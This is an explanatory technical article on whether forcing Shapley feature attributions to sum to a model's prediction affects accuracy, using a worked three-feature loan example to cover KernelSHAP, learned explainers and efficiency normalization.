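# Shapley attributions that must sum to the prediction: does enforcing the sum change accuracy?

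## What does it mean for attributions to sum to the prediction?

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature a number, called its attribution, that measures how much the feature raised or lowered the output. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.6, on a scale where an applicant the bank knows nothing about scores 0. An attribution method might assign 0.35 of that score to the applicant's existing debts, 0.25 to a short work history and nothing to the postcode.

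Those three numbers add up to 0.6. Only some attribution methods guarantee such a total. The best known of these is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a group's joint earnings among its members. Exact Shapley values always have the right total, but the computation roughly doubles with each added feature. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks, called learned explainers, to estimate the values in one forward pass. These networks don't produce the right total by themselves, so their designers must either force the sum or accept a discrepancy. Whether forcing the sum changes accuracy depends a good deal on how one defines it.

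### Masking and the baseline prediction

Applying Shapley's rule to a model requires knowing what the model would output with only some of the features. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so the analyst simulates their absence, which is called masking. The value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are known.

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common ways to mask features. A single-reference value function replaces each masked feature with a fixed value, such as zero or the population mean. A marginal value function replaces masked features with values from a reference dataset and averages the model's outputs. A conditional value function averages only over inputs consistent with the known features. If the known feature is "retired" and the masked one is age, marginal masking produces some retired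 25-year-olds, while conditional masking mostly avoids them. The conditional version is harder to compute. *FastSHAP* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) approximates it with a surrogate, a second network trained to reproduce the original model's outputs from masked inputs.

Two values of v matter most for the sum. With nothing masked, v(N) is the ordinary prediction, where N stands for the full set of features. (With a surrogate it is the surrogate's version of that prediction, which should be close.) With everything masked, v(∅) is the baseline prediction. Under single-reference masking the baseline is the model's output for the reference input; under the other two it is the average output over the data. The efficiency axiom then says that the attributions φ₁, …, φₙ of the n features must satisfy

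φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).

So the total depends on the baseline and on no other aspect of the masking. Marginal and conditional masking give the same total on the same data, but they generally distribute it differently unless the features are independent.

In game theory, v(∅) is zero by definition because a group with no members earns nothing. For a model, v(∅) is the baseline prediction, which need not be zero. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives both versions of the axiom, and the version for models includes the baseline prediction as an extra term, φ₀. Subtracting v(∅) from every value of v turns one version into the other without changing the attributions, because Shapley's rule uses only differences between values.

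### The Shapley formula and its axioms

Number the features of the loan example: 1 is the short work history, 2 the debts, 3 the postcode. Let the value function be

v(∅) = 0, v(1) = 0.1, v(2) = 0.2, v(3) = 0, v(12) = 0.6, v(13) = 0.1, v(23) = 0.2, v(123) = 0.6.

Work history alone raises the score by 0.1 and debts alone raise it by 0.2, but together they raise it by 0.6. The postcode never changes the score. The extra 0.3 is hard to attribute because it appears only when the model has both work history and debts.

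Shapley's answer is to reveal the features one at a time, note how much each one changes the output when it arrives, and average over every possible order of arrival. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, write the Shapley value of a feature in just this way. Three features can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Feature 1 adds | Feature 2 adds | Feature 3 adds | Total |
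|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.6 |

The Shapley values are 0.25, 0.35 and 0. Each of the first two values is the feature's contribution alone plus half of the extra 0.3. The table also shows why the values sum to v(123) − v(∅). Every row starts at v(∅) and ends at v(123), so the steps in each row add up to that difference, and averaging the rows leaves the total unchanged.

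Many orders repeat the same comparison, so the usual formula groups them by the set S of features that arrived before feature i:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the feature's marginal contribution to S. The first is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. With three features that share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each set of one and 1/3 for the set of two. For feature 1 the formula gives 0.1/3 + 0.4/6 + 0.1/6 + 0.4/3 = 0.25, as in the table.

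Shapley did not start from the averaging. As Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, recounts, Shapley wrote down conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only one rule meets them all:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole, v(N) − v(∅).
- Symmetry: two features that contribute the same to every set get the same attribution.
- Null player: a feature that contributes nothing to any set gets zero.
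- Linearity: if one adds two value functions together, the attributions add as well. (Serrano calls this additivity.)

In the example, one common shortcut scores each feature by how much the output drops when only that feature is removed, which gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0. This rule satisfies symmetry, null player and linearity, but its scores total 0.9 instead of 0.6 because it counts the extra 0.3 twice. Scoring each feature by its effect on its own gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which total 0.3 because this rule leaves out the extra. An equal split of 0.2 each has the right total but fails the null player axiom, since the postcode gets a third of the credit despite having no effect. Efficiency therefore rules out some scoring rules, but it isn't enough without the other axioms.

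The list of axioms varies between authors. Shapley's original version, which Sobolev gives in *Shapley value*, an entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, has three axioms, and its efficiency axiom also covers null players. It requires that if only the members of some set T ever affect the outcome, their shares must add up to v(T). In the example, features 1 and 2 form such a set, so their attributions must sum to 0.6. All three features also form such a set, and their attributions must sum to 0.6 too, which leaves nothing for feature 3. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that uniqueness holds even if the axioms are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the game in question, so someone explaining just one prediction need not impose them on every conceivable game.

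In 1985 Peyton Young replaced linearity and the null player axiom with a condition on marginal contributions, and again arrived at the Shapley value. Lundberg and Lee built on Young's theorem in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced the widely used SHAP method, and claimed that symmetry was redundant in their setting. Van Batenburg gives a counterexample and restores the axiom. All of these sets of axioms include efficiency.

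The requirement that attributions sum to the prediction has several names. Lundberg and Lee called it "efficiency" in 2016 and "local accuracy" in 2017. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) calls the corresponding property of its method, integrated gradients, "completeness". Later papers treat the names as interchangeable. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) equates completeness with efficiency, and *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) lists "local accuracy (or efficiency)" as one property.

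None of the names is ideal. "Efficiency" has nothing to do with computing speed, although papers on fast Shapley estimation use the word in both senses. The term comes from economics, where it means that nothing is wasted, and Serrano thinks it is imprecise even there. Paying out everything the full group earns is efficient only if the members could not have earned more by splitting into smaller groups. "Local accuracy" is probably the most misleading of the three, because it suggests that the model's prediction is correct. The axiom only requires the attributions to add up to the model's output, so the Shapley values for the applicant with the score of 0.6 add up to 0.6 even if that applicant is in fact perfectly safe.

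### Three meanings of accuracy

Predictive accuracy is how well a model predicts the true label. Researchers measure it on held-out test data, usually by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is calculated without using attributions. For a yes-or-no label, AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

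Estimation error is the distance between estimated attributions and the exact Shapley values of the same model under the same value function. Suppose a learned explainer outputs 0.20, 0.30 and 0.04 for the loan applicant. These are off by 0.05, 0.05 and 0.04, for a total squared error of 0.0066. They also sum to 0.54 instead of 0.6, and the difference of 0.06 is the efficiency gap. An explainer can have no estimation error even when the model it explains predicts poorly. For example, a useless model that gives every applicant the same score has Shapley values of exactly zero, which an explainer could learn perfectly.

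Measuring estimation error requires the exact Shapley values, which are hard to compute because they depend on the model's output for every subset of features. Three features have eight subsets, but the tabular datasets that Jethani and colleagues used have between 12 and 96 features, which gives between 4,096 and about 8 × 10²⁸ subsets for each prediction. Researchers therefore usually run a sampling estimator until it converges and use the result as ground truth. The standard choice is KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, which draws random subsets of features, records the model's output on each, and finds the attributions by a weighted least-squares fit.

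Covert and Lee (2020) show in *Improving KernelSHAP* that KernelSHAP's estimates converge to the exact Shapley values as the number of samples grows, provided the value function is bounded. They could not prove that KernelSHAP is unbiased for a finite number of samples, so they derived a version that provably is, and compared the two over 250 runs on one prediction from census income data. Nearly all the error in both came from variance rather than bias, and the original had less variance. The unbiased version's variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so halving its typical error takes four times as many. One can estimate the variance from the samples themselves and use it to decide when to stop sampling.

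Jethani and colleagues ran KernelSHAP to convergence in this way and measured how far each faster method's attributions were from the result. The converged values are still estimates, though far more accurate than the ones they are used to judge. They also apply to only one value function. Attributions from an explainer trained with marginal masking would look wrong when compared with conditional Shapley values, even if they matched the marginal Shapley values perfectly.

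For images even this is out of reach. Jethani and colleagues divide each picture into a grid of 14 by 14 patches, and 196 patches have around 10⁵⁹ subsets. They turn instead to inclusion and exclusion tests, which ask whether the attributions pick out the parts of the input that matter to the model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a separate evaluation model to imitate the original on partly masked images, with every subset of patches equally likely.
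2. Label 1,000 images with the original model's own top prediction.
3. Rank each image's patches by attribution, then keep only the highest-ranked ones (inclusion) or remove them (exclusion), in growing proportions from 0 to 100%.
4. Record how often the evaluation model still gives the original label, and take the area under the resulting curve.

A good explanation has a high inclusion score and a low exclusion score. Both scores are areas under a curve and are also called AUC, but they are unrelated to the AUC that measures prediction. The "accuracy" on each curve is agreement with the original model, not with the truth.

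In the loan example, the Shapley values rank feature 2 first and feature 1 second. Keeping only feature 2 gives an output of 0.2, and adding feature 1 raises it to the full 0.6. Removing feature 2 cuts the output to 0.1. If feature 1 were ranked first, keeping only that feature would give 0.1 and removing it would leave 0.2, so the Shapley ranking does better on both tests. But both tests use only the ranking, so attributions of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.01 would score as well as the exact values, even though they sum to 0.06 instead of 0.6.

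The two tests also don't always agree. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Jethani and colleagues found that a version of KernelSHAP had the best inclusion score of eight methods, 0.86, but ranked third on exclusion.

### Explaining a finished model

Most learned explainers work on a model that is already trained. Jethani and colleagues use three networks with separate parameters: the original model, a surrogate that handles masked inputs, and the explainer. Training the explainer involves repeatedly querying the value function and adjusting the explainer's parameters to fit the outputs, which leaves the original model's parameters unchanged.

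No constraint on such an explainer can therefore change the model's predictions, because the explainer isn't part of the calculation that produces them. A designer may correct the attributions afterwards, penalise the efficiency gap during the explainer's training, or ignore the gap. The attributions will differ, and their estimation error and scores on inclusion and exclusion tests may differ too, but the loan applicant's score is still 0.6 and the model's AUC on the test data is the same.

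Accuracy can suffer only when the same network produces both the predictions and the attributions. In *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression*, Alkhatib, Bresson and colleagues (2025) train such a network, ViaSHAP, which predicts by summing the attributions it outputs. Training adjusts one set of parameters to reduce both the prediction error on the true labels and the attributions' error as estimates of Shapley values. A change that improves the attributions can therefore make the predictions worse or better, and experiments are needed to find out which.

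## What does the sum constraint do in the regression that defines Shapley values?

Shapley values can be found by regression as well as by averaging over orders of arrival. The regression approximates the value function with an additive model, which predicts the output for any set of known features by adding their attributions to the baseline prediction. If features interact, no choice of attributions matches every output, so the regression minimizes the weighted squared errors. Charnes, Golany and colleagues proved in 1988 that under one particular weighting, and with the baseline plus all the attributions required to equal the full prediction, the best fit is exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee reached the same result for machine-learning models in 2017 and acknowledged the earlier econometrics work in a footnote.

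KernelSHAP solves this regression, and FastSHAP trains its learned explainer on the same squared errors. Dropping the sum constraint changes the solution, but the change is simple enough to work out exactly.

### The regression and its weights

The problem is to choose φ₁, …, φₙ so as to minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φᵢ over the features i in S) ]²

subject to φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ = v(N) − v(∅).

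The outer sum runs over every set S that contains at least one feature but not all of them. The weights, which make up the Shapley kernel, are

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|) ],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. Very small and very large sets weigh the most. With 12 features, a set of one feature has 252 times the weight of a set of six, and a set of eleven has the same weight as a set of one. In the loan example, with three features, all six sets happen to have the same weight, so the fit is ordinary least squares.

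The kernel's weight formula divides by zero for the empty set and the full set. Lundberg and Lee treat both weights as infinite, as they did in their 2016 paper. Any error on either set would then make the loss infinite, so the additive model has to match v(∅) and v(N) exactly. Matching v(∅) fixes the model's intercept, and matching v(N) as well enforces the efficiency axiom. Jethani and colleagues leave both sets out of the kernel and state the efficiency constraint separately, which is equivalent.

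Lundberg and Lee's proof has gaps, which Van Batenburg fills. The full proof uses the sum constraint to write the last attribution as the required total minus all the others. This leaves an unconstrained regression with n − 1 unknowns, and setting the derivatives to zero solves it. The coefficient of each v(S) in the solution matches its coefficient in the Shapley formula.

### The full prediction enters only through the constraint

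The sum constraint makes the fit worse, but it also adds to the regression v(N), the prediction that the attributions are meant to explain. The squared errors involve v(S) only for sets S that are neither empty nor full, so v(N) appears only in the constraint.

To see why this matters, change one number in the loan example. Let the model output 0.9 instead of 0.6 when it has all three features, and leave the other seven values as they were. All the squared errors are the same as before, so a regression without the constraint gives the same attributions for both models. But the Shapley values are different. In the Shapley formula v(N) appears once for each feature, with weight 1/n, so adding 0.3 to the full prediction adds 0.1 to every feature. The values go from 0.25, 0.35 and 0 to 0.35, 0.45 and 0.1. (The postcode now deserves some credit, because adding it to the other two features raises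 the output from 0.6 to 0.9.)

No amount of extra data on partly masked inputs can make up for leaving out v(N).

### What happens without it

Let S be a random set of features, drawn with probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight, and let s be the column vector with a one for each feature in S and a zero for every other feature. Two averages determine the fit. One is the matrix M = E[ssᵀ], whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that S contains both i and j. The other is the vector b = E[s(v(S) − v(∅))], which depends on the model's outputs.

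Covert and Lee calculate the entries of M. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, because a set and its complement have equal weight and each feature is in exactly one of them. The off-diagonal entries all equal the same value, c, because the kernel depends only on the size of a set. For three features, c is 1/6, since only one of the six sets contains any given pair.

Let β be the attributions that minimise the squared errors without the constraint, and φ the attributions that minimise them with it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

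Mβ = b (without the constraint)

Mφ = b + λ1 (with the constraint)

where 1 is a column of ones and λ is a single number, the Lagrange multiplier, which takes whatever value makes the sum come out right. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves M(φ − β) = λ1.

Each row of M contains one entry of 1/2 and n − 1 entries of c, so all its rows have the same total. Multiplying M by a column with the same number k in every place therefore gives another column with equal entries. M is invertible, so no other kind of column can do this, and φ − β must have the same number k in every place:

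φᵢ = βᵢ + k for every feature i, with k = [ v(N) − v(∅) − (β₁ + … + βₙ) ] / n.

The bracketed term is the efficiency gap of the unconstrained fit, so giving each feature an equal share of it turns the exact unconstrained solution into the exact Shapley values.

In the loan example, multiplying Mβ = b by six gives three equations:

3β₁ + β₂ + β₃ = 0.8

β₁ + 3β₂ + β₃ = 1.0

β₁ + β₂ + 3β₃ = 0.3

Each number on the right is the total output of the three sets that contain the feature in question. For feature 1, this is 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1. Adding the equations gives 5(β₁ + β₂ + β₃) = 2.1, so the attributions sum to 0.42, and the individual values are 0.19, 0.29 and −0.06. The constraint requires a sum of 0.6, which leaves a gap of 0.18. Adding a third of the gap, 0.06, to each attribution gives the Shapley values, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.

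| Known features | Model output | Fit without the constraint | Fit with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| 1, 3 | 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 2, 3 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Total squared error | | 0.036 | 0.090 |
| 1, 2, 3 (not in the fit) | 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The Shapley values fit the six masked outputs with two and a half times the squared error of the unconstrained fit. A network that learned to minimise these errors perfectly, without a separate constraint on the sum, would output 0.19, 0.29 and −0.06.

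The postcode gets −0.06 in that fit, even though it never changes the model's output, because the interaction between work history and debts raises both of their attributions. The additive model would therefore predict too much for the sets {1, 3} and {2, 3}, and a negative attribution for the postcode lowers those two predictions. In general, a feature with no effect has a Shapley value of zero, so without the constraint its attribution is exactly minus its share of the gap. The unconstrained fit still satisfies symmetry and linearity, but it violates the null player axiom as well as efficiency.

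However, the constraint doesn't change the differences between the features' attributions. Debts score 0.10 more than work history in both fits, and any test that depends only on the order of the attributions gives the same result. The constraint sets only the overall level of the attributions, while the masked outputs determine how far apart they are. If no features interact, the additive model fits every output perfectly, so the sum is right without the constraint.

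The results above are for an intercept fixed at v(∅), which FastSHAP's training loss also uses. If the intercept can vary too, the unconstrained fit in the example gives the Shapley values, 0.25, 0.35 and 0, with an intercept of −0.1. It does so only because the example's sole interaction is between two features. If the full prediction is 0.9 instead, which requires a three-way interaction, the fit gives the same three values, and each is 0.1 too low.

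### KernelSHAP and sampled subsets

KernelSHAP solves the same constrained problem on a random sample of subsets, drawn with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. The constraint needs only two evaluations of the value function, v(∅) and v(N), so the attributions have exactly the right sum even when the sample is small and the individual attributions are inaccurate.

With a sample, though, the features no longer share the correction equally. Covert and Lee's closed-form solution uses M̂, the average of ssᵀ over the subsets drawn. M̂ does not generally have the same value all along its diagonal and a single other value everywhere else. KernelSHAP still divides the whole gap among the features, but in proportion to the entries of M̂⁻¹1, which can differ between features.

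Suppose KernelSHAP draws only the subsets {1, 2}, {3}, {2} and {1, 3} in the loan example. Without the constraint, the best fit is 0.25, 0.275 and −0.075, which sums to 0.45. The constrained solution leaves feature 1 unchanged and adds 0.075 to each of the others, giving 0.25, 0.35 and 0. Adding 0.05 to each feature instead would give 0.30, 0.325 and −0.025, which is closer to the Shapley values than the unconstrained fit but not exact.

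Four of the six subsets are enough to recover the exact values because the sample consists of two complementary pairs, {1, 2} with {3} and {2} with {1, 3}, and the example has no interaction among more than two features. Mayer and Wüthrich proved in 2025 that KernelSHAP is exact under these conditions. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to higher-order interactions. Drawing subsets in complementary pairs also helps when the conditions for exactness aren't all met, and most current estimators do it.

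Covert and Lee's unbiased version of KernelSHAP estimates only b and uses the exact M, which doesn't depend on the model. Its correction is therefore an equal share for each feature at any sample size. However, its attributions vary much more from run to run than the original's. With 256 sampled subsets, their variance averaged 0.0208 over 100 census income predictions, against 0.0007 for the original. Both versions satisfy the efficiency axiom exactly, despite this roughly thirtyfold difference in variance.

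### How current estimators keep the constraint

According to Fumagalli and colleagues, standard implementations of KernelSHAP replace the infinite weights on the empty and full sets with a very large finite weight. In the loan example, giving the full set the same weight as the others raises the sum from 0.42 to about 0.49, and a hundred times that weight raises it to 0.597. Larger weights can bring the sum as close to 0.6 as one likes, but extreme weights make the equations numerically unstable. Newer methods avoid extreme weights by building the constraint into the algebra.

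In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) keep the sum fixed by starting from an equal split. In the loan example, every feature starts at 0.2, and the regression looks only for adjustments that sum to zero, which come out as 0.05, 0.15 and −0.2. The total therefore stays at 0.6 for any sample. This also turns the constrained problem into an ordinary regression, for which statisticians already know a good way to choose the sample. They draw each row with probability proportional to its leverage score, a measure of how much the row matters to the fit. For this regression, that means picking a subset size uniformly at random and then a random subset of that size.

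The resulting method, Leverage SHAP, is guaranteed with high probability to have a squared error on the masked outputs close to the lowest possible under the constraint. The number of model evaluations this requires grows only slightly faster than the number of features. In Musco and Witter's experiments, its estimation error was about half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the standard SHAP library.

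OddSHAP, introduced by Fumagalli and colleagues, keeps the exact constraint but fits a richer model than an additive one. It uses the fact that any value function is the sum of an odd part and an even part. The odd part is half the difference between the output for a set and the output for its complement, [v(S) − v(Sᶜ)]/2, and the even part is half their sum. Shapley values depend only on the odd part. In the loan example, the odd part is −0.05 for {1}, 0.05 for {2}, −0.3 for {3} and −0.3 for the empty set. Subtracting the empty set's value from the other three gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0. These are the Shapley values, because removing the even part has removed the interaction. With larger interactions, some of the complexity remains in the odd part, and OddSHAP has to model it.

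OddSHAP works in three steps:

1. Sample subsets in complementary pairs and run the model on them.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees (an ensemble of small decision trees) to the outputs, and use them to pick out the strongest interactions among odd numbers of features.
3. Fit a regression with one term for each feature and one for each of those interactions, subject to the constraint, and compute the Shapley values of the fitted function.

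Each term in the regression belongs to a set of features T. It equals +1 when an even number of T's features are known and −1 when an odd number are, and the regression finds a coefficient β_T for it. There is also an intercept. With no features known, every term is +1, so the intercept plus the sum of the coefficients must equal v(∅). With all features known, every term is −1 because T has an odd number of members, so the intercept minus that sum must equal v(N). Solving the two equations gives

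intercept = [ v(N) + v(∅) ] / 2

sum of the coefficients = −[ v(N) − v(∅) ] / 2.

For the loan applicant these are 0.3 and −0.3. OddSHAP fixes the intercept in advance and constrains the coefficients to the required sum, using the same kind of projection as Musco and Witter. It then converts the coefficients to Shapley values by splitting each −2β_T equally among the members of T. Each term is fully distributed, so the Shapley values add up to −2 times the sum of the coefficients, which is v(N) − v(∅). In the example, the coefficients are −0.125, −0.175 and 0, and the conversion again gives 0.25, 0.35 and 0.

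The guarantee does not hold when the sample has fewer than ten subsets per feature, because OddSHAP then skips the regression and returns the Shapley values of the fitted trees. Those values sum to the trees' full prediction minus the trees' baseline, which may differ from the original model's full prediction minus its baseline.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared eleven estimators on eight value functions with between 14 and 101 features, using roughly 100 model evaluations per feature. OddSHAP had the best average rank, 1.5, compared with 3.25 for Leverage SHAP. On a cancer dataset with 30 features, its mean squared error was about an eighth of Leverage SHAP's. Leverage SHAP is in effect OddSHAP without the interactions, and both produce attributions that sum exactly to the prediction. The improvement therefore comes from modeling interactions and doesn't show whether the constraint affects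 accuracy.

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) replaces the regression with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that passes almost exactly through the outputs it has observed and estimates its own uncertainty elsewhere. The method uses that uncertainty to choose which subsets to evaluate next. It imposes no separate sum constraint, but its first evaluations always include the empty and full sets. Because the fitted function nearly matches v(∅) and v(N), its Shapley values have nearly the right sum. Across 14 value functions, ShapleyOG had a lower average error than OddSHAP at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, although OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner when each evaluation took only a hundredth of a second.

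## How can a neural network be made to output attributions with the right sum?

KernelSHAP and its successors solve a new regression for every prediction they explain, while a learned explainer does most of the computation once, during training. A regression solver can constrain the attributions to sum to exactly v(N) − v(∅). But a network with n outputs can produce any n numbers, so the designer has to add something that fixes their sum, or at least pushes it towards the right value.

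### Training on the Shapley loss

One could compute exact Shapley values for many inputs and train a network to imitate them, but this would be extremely slow. Jethani and colleagues instead use the squared errors from the regression as the training loss, called the Shapley loss. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw an input from the training data and, if the model is a classifier, one of its classes.
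2. Run the explainer on the input to get attributions φ̂₁, …, φ̂ₙ for that class.
3. Draw a subset S of the features, with probability proportional to its Shapley kernel weight.
4. Evaluate v(S) and compute [ v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of φ̂ᵢ over the features i in S) ]².
5. Adjust the explainer's parameters slightly to reduce this error.

Suppose the explainer outputs 0.20, 0.30 and 0.00 for the loan applicant, and step 3 draws work history and debts. The model's output for these two features is 0.6, but their attributions sum to 0.5, so the update raises both. If step 3 draws debts alone, the output is 0.2 and the attribution is 0.30, so the update lowers it. Over many subsets, these adjustments balance out at the weighted least-squares fit. The network uses the same parameters for every applicant, so it can apply what it learns from one to similar ones.

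A single subset gives a very noisy update. To reduce the noise, Jethani and colleagues average over a batch of inputs, compute the loss for all classes at once, draw 32 to 64 subsets per input for tabular data, and pair each subset with its complement. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) applies the same loss to a larger image network, starting from an already trained network because explainers of this kind are hard to train from scratch.

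Because the Shapley loss leaves out the full set of features, a perfectly trained network would output the unconstrained fit, which is 0.19, 0.29 and −0.06 for the loan applicant.

### Normalizing during training or only afterwards

The most common remedy is additive efficient normalization. It computes the efficiency gap

g = v(N) − v(∅) − (φ̂₁ + … + φ̂ₙ)

and adds g/n to every attribution. For the estimates 0.20, 0.30 and 0.00 the gap is 0.1, so each feature receives 0.033 and the result is 0.233, 0.333 and 0.033.

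A designer can apply this correction inside the training loop, between steps 2 and 4, so that the loss measures the error of the corrected attributions. Adding the same number to all the raw outputs then has no effect, because the correction subtracts it. The network only has to learn how far each feature's attribution lies above or below an equal split, which for the loan applicant means 0.05, 0.15 and −0.2. Jethani and colleagues train their tabular explainers this way, and Covert and colleagues do the same for images. *OperatorSHAP* (Stiller, Czaja and colleagues, 2026) also uses this method, to explain networks that predict physical quantities such as airflow.

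Another option is to train the explainer without any constraint and correct its outputs only at inference. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) does this for agents that choose actions step by step, with an explainer that attributes the probability of an action to the features the agent observes. Beechey and Şimşek argue that a perfectly trained explainer gives exact Shapley values after the correction.

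Their conclusion is right, but they wrongly state in the proof that the correction preserves the minimizer of the unconstrained loss. In the loan example, the correction raises the total squared error from 0.036 to 0.090. The corrected values are exact because the unconstrained fit misses every Shapley value by the same amount.

With perfect training, then, it makes no difference when the correction happens. Real networks stop short of the minimum, and there it can matter. Near its minimum, the unconstrained Shapley loss splits into a penalty for errors in the overall level of the attributions and a penalty for errors in the differences between them. Using the matrix M from the previous section, one can work out that an error in the level costs

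nH − (n − 1) times as much, where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1),

as an error in the differences with the same total squared size. The factor is 2.5 for the loan example, about 25 for 12 features and about 950 for the 196 patches of an image. Without normalization, training therefore puts most of its pressure on the level, which the later correction overwrites anyway. This may be part of the reason why Jethani and colleagues got lower estimation error from normalizing during training.

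Enforcing the sum during training also has a theoretical benefit. Covert and colleagues prove that for an explainer that satisfies the constraint,

average distance to the exact Shapley values ≤ √( 2H × (L − L\*) ),

where L is the explainer's Shapley loss and L\* is the loss of the exact Shapley values. Lowering the loss towards L\* therefore forces the estimation error towards zero, even though training never uses exact values. The bound needs the constraint because an unconstrained explainer can have a loss below L\*, as the 0.036 and 0.090 of the loan example show. In practice nobody knows L\*, so the bound justifies the training method but doesn't tell a user how large the error is.

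### Why an equal split reduces the error

Jethani and colleagues take the correction from game theory and credit it to *The Family of Least Square Values for Transferable Utility Games* (Ruiz, Valenciano and Zarzuelo, 1998). *Individual weighted excess and least square values*, by Zhang, van den Brink and colleagues, traces the idea of adding the same constant to every share back to a 1987 report by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman.

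The correction is a projection that moves the estimates to the nearest point where the sum is right. Let δᵢ be the amount added to the estimate for feature i. The nearest point minimizes δ₁² + … + δₙ² subject to the δᵢ summing to g. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for the constraint, setting the derivatives to zero gives 2δᵢ = ν for every i. The δᵢ are therefore all equal, so each is g/n.

(The appendix in which Jethani and colleagues derive this has a sign slip. The solution printed there subtracts g/n instead of adding it, which would turn 0.20, 0.30 and 0.00 into 0.167, 0.267 and −0.033 and double the gap. The formula in their main text and their training algorithm both have the correct sign.)

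The projection also brings the estimates closer to the exact Shapley values. Let eᵢ = φᵢ − φ̂ᵢ be the error for feature i. The exact values have the right sum, so the errors add up to g. Normalization reduces each error by g/n, and expanding the squares gives

Σ (eᵢ − g/n)² = Σ eᵢ² − 2(g/n) Σ eᵢ + g²/n = Σ eᵢ² − g²/n.

The left side is the total squared error after normalization, and Σ eᵢ² is the total before. Normalization therefore reduces this error by exactly g²/n, whatever the estimates were, so it never increases it. Jethani and colleagues prove the same thing with the Pythagorean theorem, since the correction is perpendicular to the remaining error. In the loan example, g²/n is 0.1²/3, or about 0.0033, and the squared error falls from 0.005 to about 0.0017.

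Since the squared error after normalization can't be negative, the squared error before it must be at least g²/n. One can compute this minimum without knowing the exact Shapley values, because it depends only on the gap g and the number of features n. It is zero when the gap is zero, and it shrinks as the number of features grows. For an image with 196 patches, a gap of 0.5 only proves a total squared error of at least 0.0013.

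The proof assumes that v(N) and v(∅) come from the same value function as the exact Shapley values. Suppose a surrogate's full prediction for the applicant is 0.57 while the original model's is 0.6. If the goal is to estimate the surrogate's Shapley values, correcting the sum to 0.6 would make even perfect estimates worse.

### What normalization can't fix

The guarantee covers the total squared error, so the error for a single feature can still grow. In the loan example, the errors for work history and debts shrink from 0.05 to 0.017, but the postcode's attribution, which was correctly zero, becomes 0.033. The correction splits the gap equally because it doesn't identify which features caused it, so even a feature with no effect on the model gets the same share as the others.

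The guarantee also doesn't cover the total absolute error, which normalization can increase. Suppose an explainer outputs −0.05, 0.35 and 0, and only the attribution for work history is wrong, too low by 0.3. Normalization adds 0.1 to each attribution, which leaves errors of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.06, but the total absolute error rises from 0.3 to 0.4.

Normalization also doesn't turn an arbitrary attribution rule into the Shapley value. Scoring each feature by the drop in output when only that feature is removed gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0, which normalization changes to 0.3, 0.4 and −0.1. Scoring each feature by the change in output when only that feature is present gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0, which normalization changes to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Both normalized rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and linearity, but they fail the null player axiom because they give a nonzero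 score to the third feature, which has no effect. The Shapley value is only one of the family of rules that satisfy those first three axioms, which Ruiz and colleagues described, as Zhang and colleagues recount. Normalizing the unconstrained fit gives the exact Shapley value because that fit already has the right differences between features.

An equal shift doesn't change those differences, so the features keep the same ranking. Inclusion and exclusion tests that rank features from the most positive attribution to the most negative therefore give exactly the same scores with and without inference-only normalization. Such tests can't show whether the correction helped, even when the estimation error has fallen a lot.

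Ranking by absolute value, as people often do to find the most influential features in either direction, can change the order. If A has 0.04 and B has −0.06, B comes first. Adding 0.05 to both gives 0.09 and −0.01, so A comes first. Normalizing during training can also change the ranking, because the network then learns different parameters and may output different differences between features.

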